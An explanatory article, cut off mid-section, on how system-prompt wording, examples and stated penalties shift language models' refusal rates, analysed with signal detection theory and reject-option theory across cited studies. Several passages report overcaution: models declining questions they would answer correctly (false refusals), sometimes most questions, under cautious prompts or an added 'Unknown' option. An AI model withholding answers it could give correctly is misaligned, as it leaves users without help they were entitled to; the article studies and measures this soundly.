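# Using system prompts to make a language model more cautious or more forthcoming, and testing whether its refusals stay well chosen

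## What a refusal rate mixes together

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a language model receives before the user's message. The company or developer deploying the model usually writes it, and the user often never sees it. It can set the model's tone, language or range of topics, and it can also change how readily the model declines to answer. Adding a line such as "If you are not certain, say that you do not know" may make the same model decline far more questions, without any retraining. If the prompt instead asks for a best guess every time, the model may decline hardly any.

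*Abstention* means declining a factual question, for example with "I don't know". A *safety refusal* means declining a request because fulfilling it could cause harm. *Refusal* covers both. The *refusal rate* is the share of questions a model declines, and *coverage* is the share it answers.

A higher refusal rate does not necessarily mean that a model knows its limits. A model that declined every question would never state a falsehood, but its refusals would carry no information about what it knows. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* that an instruction to be more cautious can raise the refusal rate without making the model better at picking which questions to refuse. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested open models with explicit rules for when to abstain and similarly found that frequent abstention was not evidence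 that a model was following the rule.

The trouble is that the rate depends on two properties of the model at once. *Refusal propensity* is how readily the model declines, whatever the question. *Discrimination* is how well its refusals separate the questions it should decline from the ones it should answer. (The rate also depends on how hard the questions are, so a fair comparison of two prompts needs the same questions for both.)

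Discrimination is also different from knowledge, because a model can be good at trivia but poor at telling which of its answers to withhold. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) gave four open models thousands of trivia questions and measured how well the probability each model assigned to its answer indicated whether the answer was right. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct was the most accurate, at 63%, but its confidence was the least informative. Llama-3-8B-Base was the least accurate, at 48%, but its confidence was the most informative, twice as informative as Gemma's. Four models are too few to conclude that knowing more makes self-assessment worse, and the two rankings were unrelated on a second question set.

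### The four outcomes

A direct way to check a refusal on a factual question is to make the model answer anyway. Pan and colleagues run the questions once with refusal allowed, then ask the declined ones again under a system prompt that forbids refusal. The model's reply to this second request is its *forced answer*. Each question then falls into one of four cells.

| | Wrong if forced | Right if forced |
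|---|---|---|
| **Declined** | Hit: the refusal kept back an error | False alarm: the refusal kept back a right answer |
| **Answered** | Miss: the user gets a wrong answer | Correct rejection: the user gets a right answer |

The names come from signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people detect faint sounds and lights. Declining counts as the positive response, so a hit is declining a question the model would get wrong, and a false alarm, also known as a false refusal, is declining one it would get right. The names fit a little awkwardly, since in the "correct rejection" cell the model answers correctly.

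Suppose a developer tries three system prompts on 100 questions, of which the model would get 50 right and 50 wrong if forced to answer. This difficulty is realistic for small models, since the ones Moon forced to answer got between 35% and 61% of questions right. Prompt A is the ordinary prompt, and prompts B and C both ask for more caution, in different words.

| Prompt | Declined, wrong if forced | Declined, right if forced | Coverage | Accuracy on answered questions |
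|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | 75% | 60% |
| B | 40 | 21 | 39% | 74% |
| C | 33 | 28 | 39% | 56% |

B and C both have a refusal rate of 61%, but of the 39 questions still answered, B gets 29 right and C gets 22. A developer who looked only at the refusal rate would miss this difference. Perfectly chosen refusals at the same rate would cover all 50 questions the model would get wrong, plus 11 others, leaving 39 correct answers. Declining 61 questions at random would leave about half of the remaining answers right, and C's 56% is not far above that.

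Comparing two policies that answer the same share of questions, such as B and C here, is called comparing them at *matched coverage*. This removes propensity from the comparison, provided the forced answers are the same under both prompts.

A and B are harder to compare by eye because their coverage differs. The differences between them fit a pure change in the model's propensity to refuse, with no change in its judgment. A model that becomes more willing to decline starts with the questions it is most doubtful about, so its later refusals withhold a larger share of right answers than its early ones. Going from A to B adds a net 36 refusals, 20 of questions the model would get wrong and 16 of questions it would get right. As a result, accuracy on answered questions rises from 60% to 74%, which could be mistaken for better judgment, and the share of refusals that kept back an error falls from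 80% (20 of 25) to 66% (40 of 61), which could be mistaken for worse.

Going from A to C also adds 36 refusals, which remove 13 wrong answers and 23 right ones. Refusing 36 of A's answered questions at random would have removed about 14 wrong answers and 22 right ones, so C's extra refusals were slightly worse than random.

### Putting a number on each

Signal detection theory replaces the single rate with two numbers, one for the propensity to decline and one for discrimination between questions the model would get wrong and those it would get right. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard account. Each case presents some amount of evidence on a single scale, and the decision maker responds "yes" when that amount passes a cutoff. For abstention, the scale can stand for doubt, and "yes" means declining. Questions the model would get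 wrong produce more doubt on average than questions it would get right, but the two groups overlap, so no cutoff catches every error without also blocking some right answers. Moving the cutoff changes the propensity to decline, but discrimination improves only when the difference in doubt between the two groups grows.

Nothing in this requires the model to contain a literal gauge of doubt. The scale is a way of describing the pattern of refusals.

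Stanislaw and Todorov cite studies of jury instructions, which are a close parallel to system prompts. In these studies, instructions about the meaning of "reasonable doubt" changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they could tell the guilty from the innocent.

The calculation starts from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of would-be-wrong questions that the model declines. The false-alarm rate FA is the share of would-be-right questions that it declines. Then:

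- d' = z(H) − z(FA)
- c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Discrimination, d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average doubt in the two groups, and it is zero when refusals are unrelated to errors. The criterion, c, measures propensity as the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the groups. A lower c means the model is more cautious and declines on less doubt.

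For prompt A, H is 20/50 = 0.40 and FA is 5/50 = 0.10. The z values are −0.25 and −1.28, so d' is 1.03 and c is 0.77. The same steps for the other two prompts give:

| Prompt | H | FA | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.42 | 1.04 | −0.32 |
| C | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.26 | −0.28 |

B differs from A only in propensity. Its cutoff is more than one standard deviation lower, and its discrimination is the same. C has about the same cutoff as B but only a quarter of the discrimination.

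Rearranging the formula gives the hit rate for a fixed d' and a given false-alarm rate: H = Φ(z(FA) + d'), where Φ is the inverse of z. With d' at 1.03, a false-alarm rate of 10% gives a hit rate of 40%, 25% gives 64%, and 42% gives 80%. These points lie on a single curve, which runs from a model that declines nothing to one that declines everything. A prompt that changes only propensity moves the model along this curve, but Prompt C moved it to a lower curve, which means it reduced d'.

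If the theory describes language models, a change that gives a model a reason to favor one response should move the criterion c and leave d' unchanged. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a test of this prediction with models judging whether texts were AI-written. The experimenters raised the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%. The criterion moved toward answering "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, and in the other 24 the model was already giving nearly the same answer to every text. The average shift in c was 1.19, while the average change in d' was 0.14, with no consistent direction. These results are good support for treating c and d' as separable, though not perfectly so.

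Some leakage can occur because, as Stanislaw and Todorov warn, d' is independent of the cutoff only if the evidence in both groups follows a normal curve with the same spread. They consider equal spread the more doubtful assumption, and it can't be tested from a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates. Cacioli could test it because the models' answer probabilities supplied a graded scale, and found ratios of spread between 0.78 and 1.18, where equality would give 1. So a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 in d' between a lenient and a cautious prompt may be an artifact of the formula. C's fall from 1.03 to 0.26 is too large to explain this way. Other measures of discrimination make weaker or different assumptions, but the table's logic applies to them too.

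The formulas also apply outside factual questions, where the same confusion arises. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two models on a benchmark that tests whether a model calls a software tool when it should. Gemma-2-9b had an accuracy of 0.65 and Phi-3.5-mini 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. Their discrimination was about equal. To improve them, a developer would need to make Gemma call the tool more often and Phi less often, but the accuracy scores don't show this difference.

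The meaning of c depends on which response a paper counts as positive. Dong and colleagues count acting, so a high c means the model is reluctant to act. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents leave a task alone when they should, counts abstaining, so c has the same sense as in the tables above. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) do the same for safety refusals in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, counting the refusal of an unsafe request as a hit. For these refusals, the standard of correctness has to come from something other than a forced answer.

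### When a model should answer

Whether A or B is the better prompt depends on how bad a wrong answer is. In the classic treatment, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. As Hellman and Raviv (1970) restate the rule in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, the system rejects an input whenever the probability of the most likely answer falls below a threshold. How bad an error is relative to a rejection determines the threshold.

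Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and a refusal earns nothing. If p is the chance of being correct, answering earns p − (1 − p)λ points on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). When λ is 1, the model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. When λ is 9, it should answer only if its chance of being correct is above 90%.

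How readily a model should answer depends on its use. For someone brainstorming who will check everything later, an error might lose only half a point. On the 100 questions, A, the ordinary prompt, then scores highest with 30, while B scores 24 and C scores 13.5. For a reference tool whose users take answers on trust, an error might lose 2 points. B then scores highest with 9, while C scores −12 and A scores −15, both worse than a model that answers nothing. B overtakes A once the penalty exceeds 0.8 points, because moving from A to B gives up 16 right answers to avoid 20 wrong ones.

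C gives seven fewer right answers than B and seven more wrong ones, so it scores lower however heavily errors are penalized. C would still discriminate poorly at a lenient setting. With its d' of 0.26 and A's false-alarm rate of 10%, it would catch only about 8 of the 50 errors, while A catches 20.

The general form of this argument belongs to the study of *selective classification*, the name that *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) adopted for classification with an option to reject. The paper splits the system into one function that produces an answer and another that decides whether to give it. It then judges the pair by coverage, the share of cases it accepts, and risk, the average loss on those cases. With a loss of 1 for each error, risk is the error rate on answered questions, so A has a risk of 40% at 75% coverage and B a risk of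 26% at 39%. A system that rejects everything has zero risk, so the trade-off between risk and coverage matters more than risk alone.

Developers do not always know how much weight to give an error. One may instead have a ceiling on the error rate and want as much coverage as possible beneath it. Another may have promised to answer a certain share of questions and want the fewest errors at that coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that these problems and Chow's all have the same kind of solution, which is to order the cases by expected loss, accept those below a cutoff and reject those above it, with some randomization for cases exactly at the cutoff. Only the cutoff depends on the goal, so a model that orders its questions better is better placed to meet any of these goals. For this reason, "refusal quality" should refer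 to discrimination rather than propensity.

All of this assumes that an accurate estimate of p is available, which is a large assumption for a language model. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. For this reason, *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026), which applies the rule to an agent that queries medical databases, calibrates its probability estimates first.

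A model's confidence can also match its accuracy on average without helping to decide which answers to withhold. Cacioli imagines a model that reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold lets through either every answer or none. A second imaginary model is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its confidence is too high on average, but a threshold of 80% would stop every error and let every right answer through.

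## Choosing the words: tone, examples and a named way to decline

A developer who wants a model to decline more or fewer questions usually starts by writing instructions in plain language. A system prompt can set a tone ("you are very cautious"), give the model permission to decline, specify the exact words of a refusal, or show worked examples in which some answers are refusals. Published prompts tend to combine several of these, which makes it hard to tell which one caused the effect. The same wording can also affect different models very differently.

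### Setting a tone

An instruction to use a cautious tone takes one line to write and applies to any topic, so the developer does not have to foresee what users will ask. But the word "cautious" does not specify how uncertain the model should be before it declines, and the instruction's effect varies widely between models.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave several models 1,000 hard factual questions from the SimpleQA dataset. They rewrote each question to have four possible answers and added a fifth option for declining. Their prompt told the models to be very careful, because "it's better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. Llama 3.1 70B declined only 4%, so few that the researchers left that model out of their analysis.

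GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer all of them, and 69.1% of the ones it chose to answer when it could decline. But when it could decline, it gave 337 fewer right answers and only 229 fewer wrong ones. If a right answer scores 1 point, declining raises the total score only when a wrong answer loses about 1.5 points or more.

The tone may not have caused all of GPT-4o's refusals. Some may have come from the prompt's warning that "some questions may have NO correct answer among the options", which was false because every question had one. A developer who borrows the prompt should leave this warning out.

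A system prompt's tone can also make a model decline more often without any mention of refusing. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a system prompt of five general principles, including "Treat all topics with respect and humility" and "Do not make assumptions without evidence", on PopQA, a set of 14,267 questions that leans toward obscure facts. Both with and without the principles, the user's message allowed the model to decline and stated the points for right answers, wrong answers and refusals. GPT-5 mini answered 69% of the questions without the principles and 56% with them.

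With the principles, GPT-5 mini declined 64% of the questions it would have got wrong, up from 48%, and 19% of those it would have got right, up from 10%. The rates with and without the principles both give a d' of about 1.2, so by that measure the model became more likely to decline but no better at distinguishing questions it would get wrong from those it would get right. Zong and colleagues instead subtract the false-alarm rate from the hit rate and find an improvement from 0.38 to 0.44. They also tested the principles separately and found that no single one accounted for the whole effect.

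### Giving permission to decline

Explicit permission to decline is useful because many models rarely decline without it. When the prompt on PopQA only asked for an answer, the three models in the main comparison by Zong and colleagues answered between 96% and almost 100% of the questions. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, recommends explicitly giving Claude "permission to admit uncertainty", which it says "can drastically reduce false information".

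That may well be true, but a model can also reduce false information by answering very few questions. Zong and colleagues tested a plain version of the permission, which began "If you truly don't know, first say 'I don't know,'" on PopQA and the harder SimpleQA-Verified. The table gives the resulting coverage.

| Model | PopQA, no permission | PopQA, with permission | SimpleQA-Verified, with permission |
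|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 99.9% | 70.4% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97% | 29.0% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Given the same sentence, one model answered most of PopQA, while Llama answered roughly 30 of the 14,267 questions. Llama got only 12% of those wrong, which would look like a success in a report that left out how few questions it answered.

The permission moved GPT-5 mini's cutoff for declining much further than Gemini's. Under this prompt, GPT-5 mini declined 88% of the questions it would have got wrong and 53% of those it would have got right, while Gemini declined 47% and 16%. The two models distinguished these questions about equally well (d' of 1.08 for GPT-5 mini and 0.90 for Gemini), but GPT-5 mini was much more inclined to decline (criterion c of −0.62, compared with 0.53 for Gemini). Different levels of knowledge don't explain the gap between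 them.

Two details limit how far these figures apply to a system prompt. The permission was in the user's message, and models that said "I don't know" were also asked to add their best guess in the same reply. They could therefore decline and still answer, which may have made them more likely to decline.

Other parts of a prompt can matter as much as the permission itself. In the version with principles and points, Zong and colleagues also asked the model to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. When they removed this seemingly neutral formatting request, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 56% to 25%. A developer who added a confidence score for an unrelated reason, such as displaying it to users, could therefore change the refusal rate without meaning to.

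### Fixing the words of a refusal

Refusals are easy to count when the prompt gives the model an exact reply to use for declining. Pan and colleagues told their models to put every answer between two markers and to write UNANSWERED there when declining, so a script could find refusals by searching for that string. A second model graded the remaining replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted, which caught refusals that were worded differently.

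Without a fixed reply, it is harder to tell a refusal from a hesitant answer. A model that writes "I'm not certain, but perhaps 1981" expresses doubt but also gives a date. Pan and colleagues used grading instructions that disregard the hedge, so this reply counts as right or wrong depending on the date. Another researcher could reasonably count it as a refusal and report a different refusal rate for the same outputs. A fixed reply makes such cases rarer, and the surrounding software can detect it and, for example, pass the question to a person or a stronger model.

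A named way to decline can lead a model to decline questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models 1,000 logic problems, each with a set of premises and a conclusion to label true or false. They then added "Unknown" as a third option, although the premises settled every problem. The models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time on average, and overall accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Adding the same option to four-option questions on subjects such as science and medicine lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

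Renaming the "Unknown" option "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" had little effect on how often the models abstained. Even the unrelated words "Triangular" and "Cerulean" changed the share of abstentions by at most 6.2 percentage points. One model's output described choosing "'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty". Moving the option to first or second place in the list also made little difference.

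The evidence from Ling and colleagues supports a weaker conclusion than their claim that models have learned to imitate the surface pattern of abstaining. When they removed the option to abstain and reran the problems the models had abstained on, the models got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. If a model can solve a share α of these problems and guesses on the rest, then α + (1 − α)/2 = 0.66, so α is 0.32. By this estimate, which the paper also gives, the models could have solved roughly a third of the problems they abstained on and could only have guessed on the others.

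On a separate set of problems, whose premises left the conclusion open, the models chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time, where that was the correct answer. Even the result with random words is understandable, because a model that has to choose between "True", "False" and "Cerulean" will almost certainly read the third option as "neither".

Offering a named way to decline changes the refusal rate even when the prompt doesn't mention caution, and the effect depends heavily on the type of question. A developer whose product asks a model for yes-or-no judgments should measure how much the extra option reduces accuracy. Renaming the option is unlikely to help much.

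### Showing worked examples

Worked examples show the model what a refusal looks like in the required format. The developer can also adjust the number of refusals among them in small steps, from zero to ten in a prompt with ten examples.

Pan and colleagues varied refusal rates with four prompts that used both examples and tone. Each prompt opened with a list of sample questions and answers, followed by an instruction. The table gives the instructions as condensed in the paper.

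| Label | Instruction | Examples answered UNANSWERED |
|---|---|---|
| Low refusal | "You only give an answer if you are confident; otherwise you return UNANSWERED" | 0 in 10 |
| Normal refusal | "You are cautious and may return UNANSWERED when unsure" | 1 in 10 |
| High refusal | "You make reasonable guesses from partial information but avoid speculation"; decline "if not very confident" | 4 in 10 |
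| Highest refusal | "You are very cautious"; choose UNANSWERED over "risking a wrong answer" | 6 in 10 |

The last column gives the shares as relative levels because Pan and colleagues varied them by model and dataset. The prompts had a large but uneven effect. On SimpleQA, the difference between the runs with the most and the fewest refusals was about twice the model's average refusal rate for Gemma-3-12B and less than half of it for Qwen2.5-72B.

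Both the instruction and the examples change from one prompt to the next, so these results don't show how much each contributed. The instructions alone would not suggest the order in the table. The "low refusal" prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, which reads as stricter than the "normal refusal" prompt, where a cautious model "may" decline. The "high refusal" prompt also seems out of order, because it opens by inviting guesses.

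If the labels match the refusal rates that the prompts produced, the examples probably affected refusals more than the wording did, at least at the low end. Testing this would require running each of the four instructions with each of the four sets of examples, 16 prompts in all. The design suited its original purpose of producing a range of refusal rates and checking whether refusal quality held steady across them, but it is less useful for deciding how to word an instruction.

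The examples also seem to carry more information about how often to decline than about which questions to decline. One is the question of when Baleka Mbete became Deputy President of South Africa. The answer is 2008 in the prompt that forbids refusals and UNANSWERED in the most cautious prompt. Because the question is the same in both, a model can learn little from it except that refusals are common.

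A developer could choose examples that match what the particular model knows. The developer would first make the model answer a few hundred questions, then use some it got wrong as examples of refusals and some it got right as examples of answers. Ten examples may be too few for the model to pick up the pattern, so this method also needs to be tested against randomly chosen examples with the same share of refusals.

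### Trying paraphrases

A prompt that fails may need only different phrasing. In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told models to decline whenever their confidence was below a stated percentage, which they varied from 0 to 100. The prompt they used for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and only 34.4% above that.

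The researchers then had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write 20 paraphrases that kept the meaning and the answer format. They compared the paraphrases at a confidence threshold of 100%. No model can be more than 100% confident, so one that followed the instruction would decline every question. Gemma declined more than 80% of the questions under 13 of the 20 paraphrases, and all the questions under the best one.

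The winning paraphrase succeeded where the original prompt failed, and it is hard to see why from the differences in wording. The original told the model what to do "if you are less than T % confident", while the paraphrase began the same condition with "Should your confidence be below". The original described the declining option as a wish "to seek the advice of an oracle LLM", meaning a model that knows all the answers, and the paraphrase described it as a wish "to access an oracle LLM for help".

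A single failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot follow an instruction. Success with one wording is also weak evidence that the instruction works reliably, since seven of the 20 paraphrases did not reach 80%.

Developers can easily copy the comparison at 100%, because it requires no answer key. But it only tests whether the model follows the instruction at the extreme. A paraphrase could pass and still lead the model to decline the wrong questions at a threshold of 60%.

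### A procedure for writing and tuning the prompts

Since nobody can read the effect of a prompt off its wording, it is safer to write a graded set and measure where each one lands. The set should keep the same refusal reply and the same format throughout, and change only the condition for declining. For a model that answers factual questions, it might look like this:

1. Always give your single best answer, even if it is a guess.
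2. Reply "I don't know" only if you have no idea of the answer.
3. Reply "I don't know" if you are unsure of the answer.
4. Reply "I don't know" unless you are confident of the answer.
5. Reply "I don't know" unless you are certain of the answer.

The order is a guess until the developer has measured coverage under each prompt. Two neighboring prompts may behave the same or be in the wrong order, and there may be a large jump between two others. If the model answers 80% of questions under one prompt and 10% under the next, adding wordings between the two or worked examples may help.

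The developer should then change one element at a time. To test the effect of including refusals in the examples, the developer could run prompts 2 and 4 with ten examples each, first with no refusals among them and then with four. Comparing runs with the same instruction shows the effect of the examples, and comparing runs with the same examples shows the effect of the instruction. The four runs together also show whether the two interact, as they would if the examples mattered only under the lenient instruction. The developer should also separately test additions that seem unrelated to refusing, such as a request for a confidence score or a new format.

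Once one or two prompts come close to the desired coverage, it helps to test several paraphrases of each. If they all give similar coverage, the developer can have some confidence in the instruction. If coverage varies widely, the chosen prompt may be fragile, and a later edit to an unrelated line could undo its effect. Zong and colleagues' results are also a reason to repeat the measurements whenever the underlying model changes, even if the prompt stays the same.

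This trial and error should use questions that don't appear in the final test. Otherwise the winning prompt will look better than it is. Suppose 20 paraphrases each have a true accuracy of 70% on the questions they lead the model to answer, and each is measured on 100 answered questions. The standard error is then about 4.6 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest measured accuracy among the 20 would average nearly 79%. The real inflation would be smaller, because the paraphrases would share many of the same questions, but testing the winner on fresh questions removes it.

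The tuning questions should resemble the ones users will ask in both difficulty and form. Under the same prompt, Zong and colleagues measured GPT-5 mini's coverage at 29.0% on one set of factual questions and 15.7% on another. The "Unknown" option, which did serious harm on true-or-false problems, did almost none on four-option ones. A prompt that a developer has tuned on trivia may produce quite different results on questions about a company's refund policy.

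## Stating a confidence threshold or a payoff in the prompt

Words such as "cautious" and "unsure" don't specify how much doubt is enough to decline. A developer can instead tell the model to answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, or state the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, and let the model work out when to answer. If models followed such rules, a developer could set the cutoff directly from how bad an error is, with much less trial and error over wording. But in published tests, a few of the strongest models partly followed the number, and many others hardly responded to it.

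### From a penalty to a threshold

The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that ordinary benchmarks reward guessing. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. On the others, a guess might earn a point but "I don't know" never does, so a developer who picks the model with the highest accuracy tends to pick one that guesses. Evaluators can subtract points for errors, but a model cannot adapt to a penalty it never sees. Kalai and colleagues therefore write the scoring rule into the question, which they call an *open rubric*.

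They describe the rule in two equivalent ways. In the penalty version, a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. These are the same payoffs as before, with L in place of λ, so answering scores higher on average than refusing when p, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t = L/(1 + L). In the reward version, a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. Answering then earns p on average, so it scores higher than refusing when p is greater than t. Subtracting t from all three reward scores and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), which are the penalty scores because t/(1 − t) = L.

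With a penalty of 3, t is 3/4. At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is −0.2 points, so the model should decline. In the reward version, declining earns 0.75 points and answering earns an expected 0.8 or 0.7 points, so the best choices are the same. Penalties of 1 and 9 give thresholds of 50% and 90%.

Kalai and colleagues used the reward version because they find it simpler to understand. For t = 0.75, they followed the question with text that begins "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and told the model that an abstention counts as 75% correct. A developer who states both a threshold and a penalty should check that they match. Moon points out that an earlier preprint of the proposal gave a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, which requires a penalty of 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold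 of 67%.

### Frontier models on SimpleQA

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested their rule on four leading models of the time, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and setting the threshold t to 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, in all cases but one. The table gives the average score per question in the penalty version, where a model that declined every question would score 0.

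| Model | Penalty 1, rule not stated | Penalty 1, rule stated | Penalty 3, rule stated | Penalty 9, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

Stating the rule helped every model at a penalty of 1. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models would have scored higher by declining every question. With a penalty of 9, the rule was to answer only when the probability of being right was above 90%, but a model that scored −1.01 or lower was right on at most 80% of the questions it answered, however many it answered.

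These scores can hide a large change in behavior. With no rule in the prompt, GPT-5 answered 49% of the questions correctly and 44% wrongly. Its score of −1.34 under a penalty of 9 implies wrong answers on only about 15% to 20% of the questions, which is still enough to make the score negative when each one loses 9 points.

A negative score also does not show that a model failed to apply the stated threshold, because its confidence estimates may be too high. If a model assigns each of its answers a 95% chance of being right, it follows a 90% rule by answering, but it will lose points overall if only 75% of those answers are right.

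The case study was mainly meant to compare ways of scoring. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With no rule stated, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy (Grok 4's fell from 49% to 36%), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the rule stated, it improved the score at every penalty. At a penalty of 0, where the prompt told the model never to abstain, the safeguard chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

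The instruction never to abstain cut GPT-5-mini's share of unanswered questions from 63.2% to 1.5%. The share of right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and the share of wrong ones rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. The model's usual caution had therefore prevented nearly ten wrong answers for every right one.

### Payoffs without a stated threshold

Some prompts give only the points, so the model has to work out the threshold itself. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* with six models from 2024, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The questions had four options and came from medical exams (MedQA), a broad set of academic subjects (MMLU) and graduate-level science (GPQA). In the strictest of the four main settings, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, which implies a threshold of 89%. In the most lenient, a right answer earned 8 points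 and a wrong one lost 1, which implies a threshold of 11%, so even a blind guess among the four options gains points on average.

The table gives average scores in the strictest setting. Declining every question would score 0.

| Prompt | MedQA | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question, no payoffs mentioned | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 |
| Payoffs stated, refusal allowed | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 |
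| Payoffs stated, with the steps laid out in one prompt | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 |
| Payoffs stated, with one prompt for each step | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 |

Stating the payoffs worked barely better than leaving them out. To find out why, Wu and colleagues used an extreme payoff in which a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point. Declining is then the best choice however sure the model is, so misjudging its own accuracy can't explain why a model answers. The models still declined only 6% to 42% of GPQA questions. When the researchers presented the same payoffs as a gamble, with four choices but no question to solve, the models declined 93% to 99% of the time.

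So the models could work out that the gamble was bad, but mostly failed to do so while also solving a science problem. Splitting the work into separate prompts helped. The model first answered the question, then estimated its confidence in a fresh prompt, then decided whether to give the answer. Final scores were usually better when the confidence prompt contained only the chosen letter, without the reasoning. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also scored better with separate prompts. On GPQA in the strictest setting, DeepSeek-R1 scored −1.68 without payoffs, −1.41 with them and −0.23 with separate prompts.

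In the lenient settings, the option to refuse hurt performance because the models sometimes refused when even a guess would have been better. Wu and colleagues recommend omitting the option in those settings. A developer of a brainstorming tool may therefore do better with a plain instruction to answer than with a low confidence threshold.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, put the payoffs in the system prompt and varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100. They tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, on grade-school mathematics, GPQA and the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. But abstention stayed nearly flat as the penalty rose, and the models kept answering almost every question. Telling them to use their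 stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

The models' own stated confidence gave them reason to decline. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51%. At penalties of 10 and above, where the threshold is at least 91%, its decisions to answer or decline were consistent with its stated confidence only 19% of the time. When Wang and colleagues applied the threshold to the stated confidence afterward, all ten models scored better on these questions. But at penalties of 10 and above, none of them scored better than they would have by declining every question, because their stated confidence was too high.

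Two features of this test may have reduced abstention. The prompt never named the threshold, and it told the models to "provide your best answer", which discourages declining. The experiment did not measure either effect, but a developer can avoid both by naming the threshold and leaving out the request for a best answer.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, compared the effect of the penalty with the effect of the instruction around it. They took 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions, removed the correct option from each and allowed the model to abstain. A correct answer was worth 4 points, although no correct option remained, and a wrong answer lost 0.5, 1 or 2 points. To exclude questions that a model could not solve, they based their main measure only on those it had answered correctly every time with the full list of options.

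As the penalty rose, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% of these questions. Changing the penalty moved this rate by at most 1.5 points in any of the six models compared. Changing the instruction had a larger effect. With the penalty fixed at 1, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 23.5% of the time when the prompt gave only the scoring rule, 21.5% when it also said to abstain if unsure, and 12.8% when it said to abstain if none of the choices was correct. Depending on the model, the rate was 8 to 30 points lower with this last instruction than with the scoring rule alone.

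The flat response to the penalty is weaker evidence than it looks. No option was right, so abstaining was best at every penalty, and a model that followed the rule perfectly would also show no change. The penalties were mild too, with implied thresholds from 11% to 33%, so a model that wrongly gave its choice a 40% chance of being right should have answered in all three cases. Still, naming the specific reason to abstain worked much better than leaving the model to infer it from the points.

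### Separating the number from the mention of abstaining

A rule such as "abstain if the probability of being correct is below 75%" sets a threshold and also tells the model that it can abstain, so either part could cause a rise in refusals. Moon separated the two by combining several thresholds with an instruction to reply with only the answer or "I abstain".

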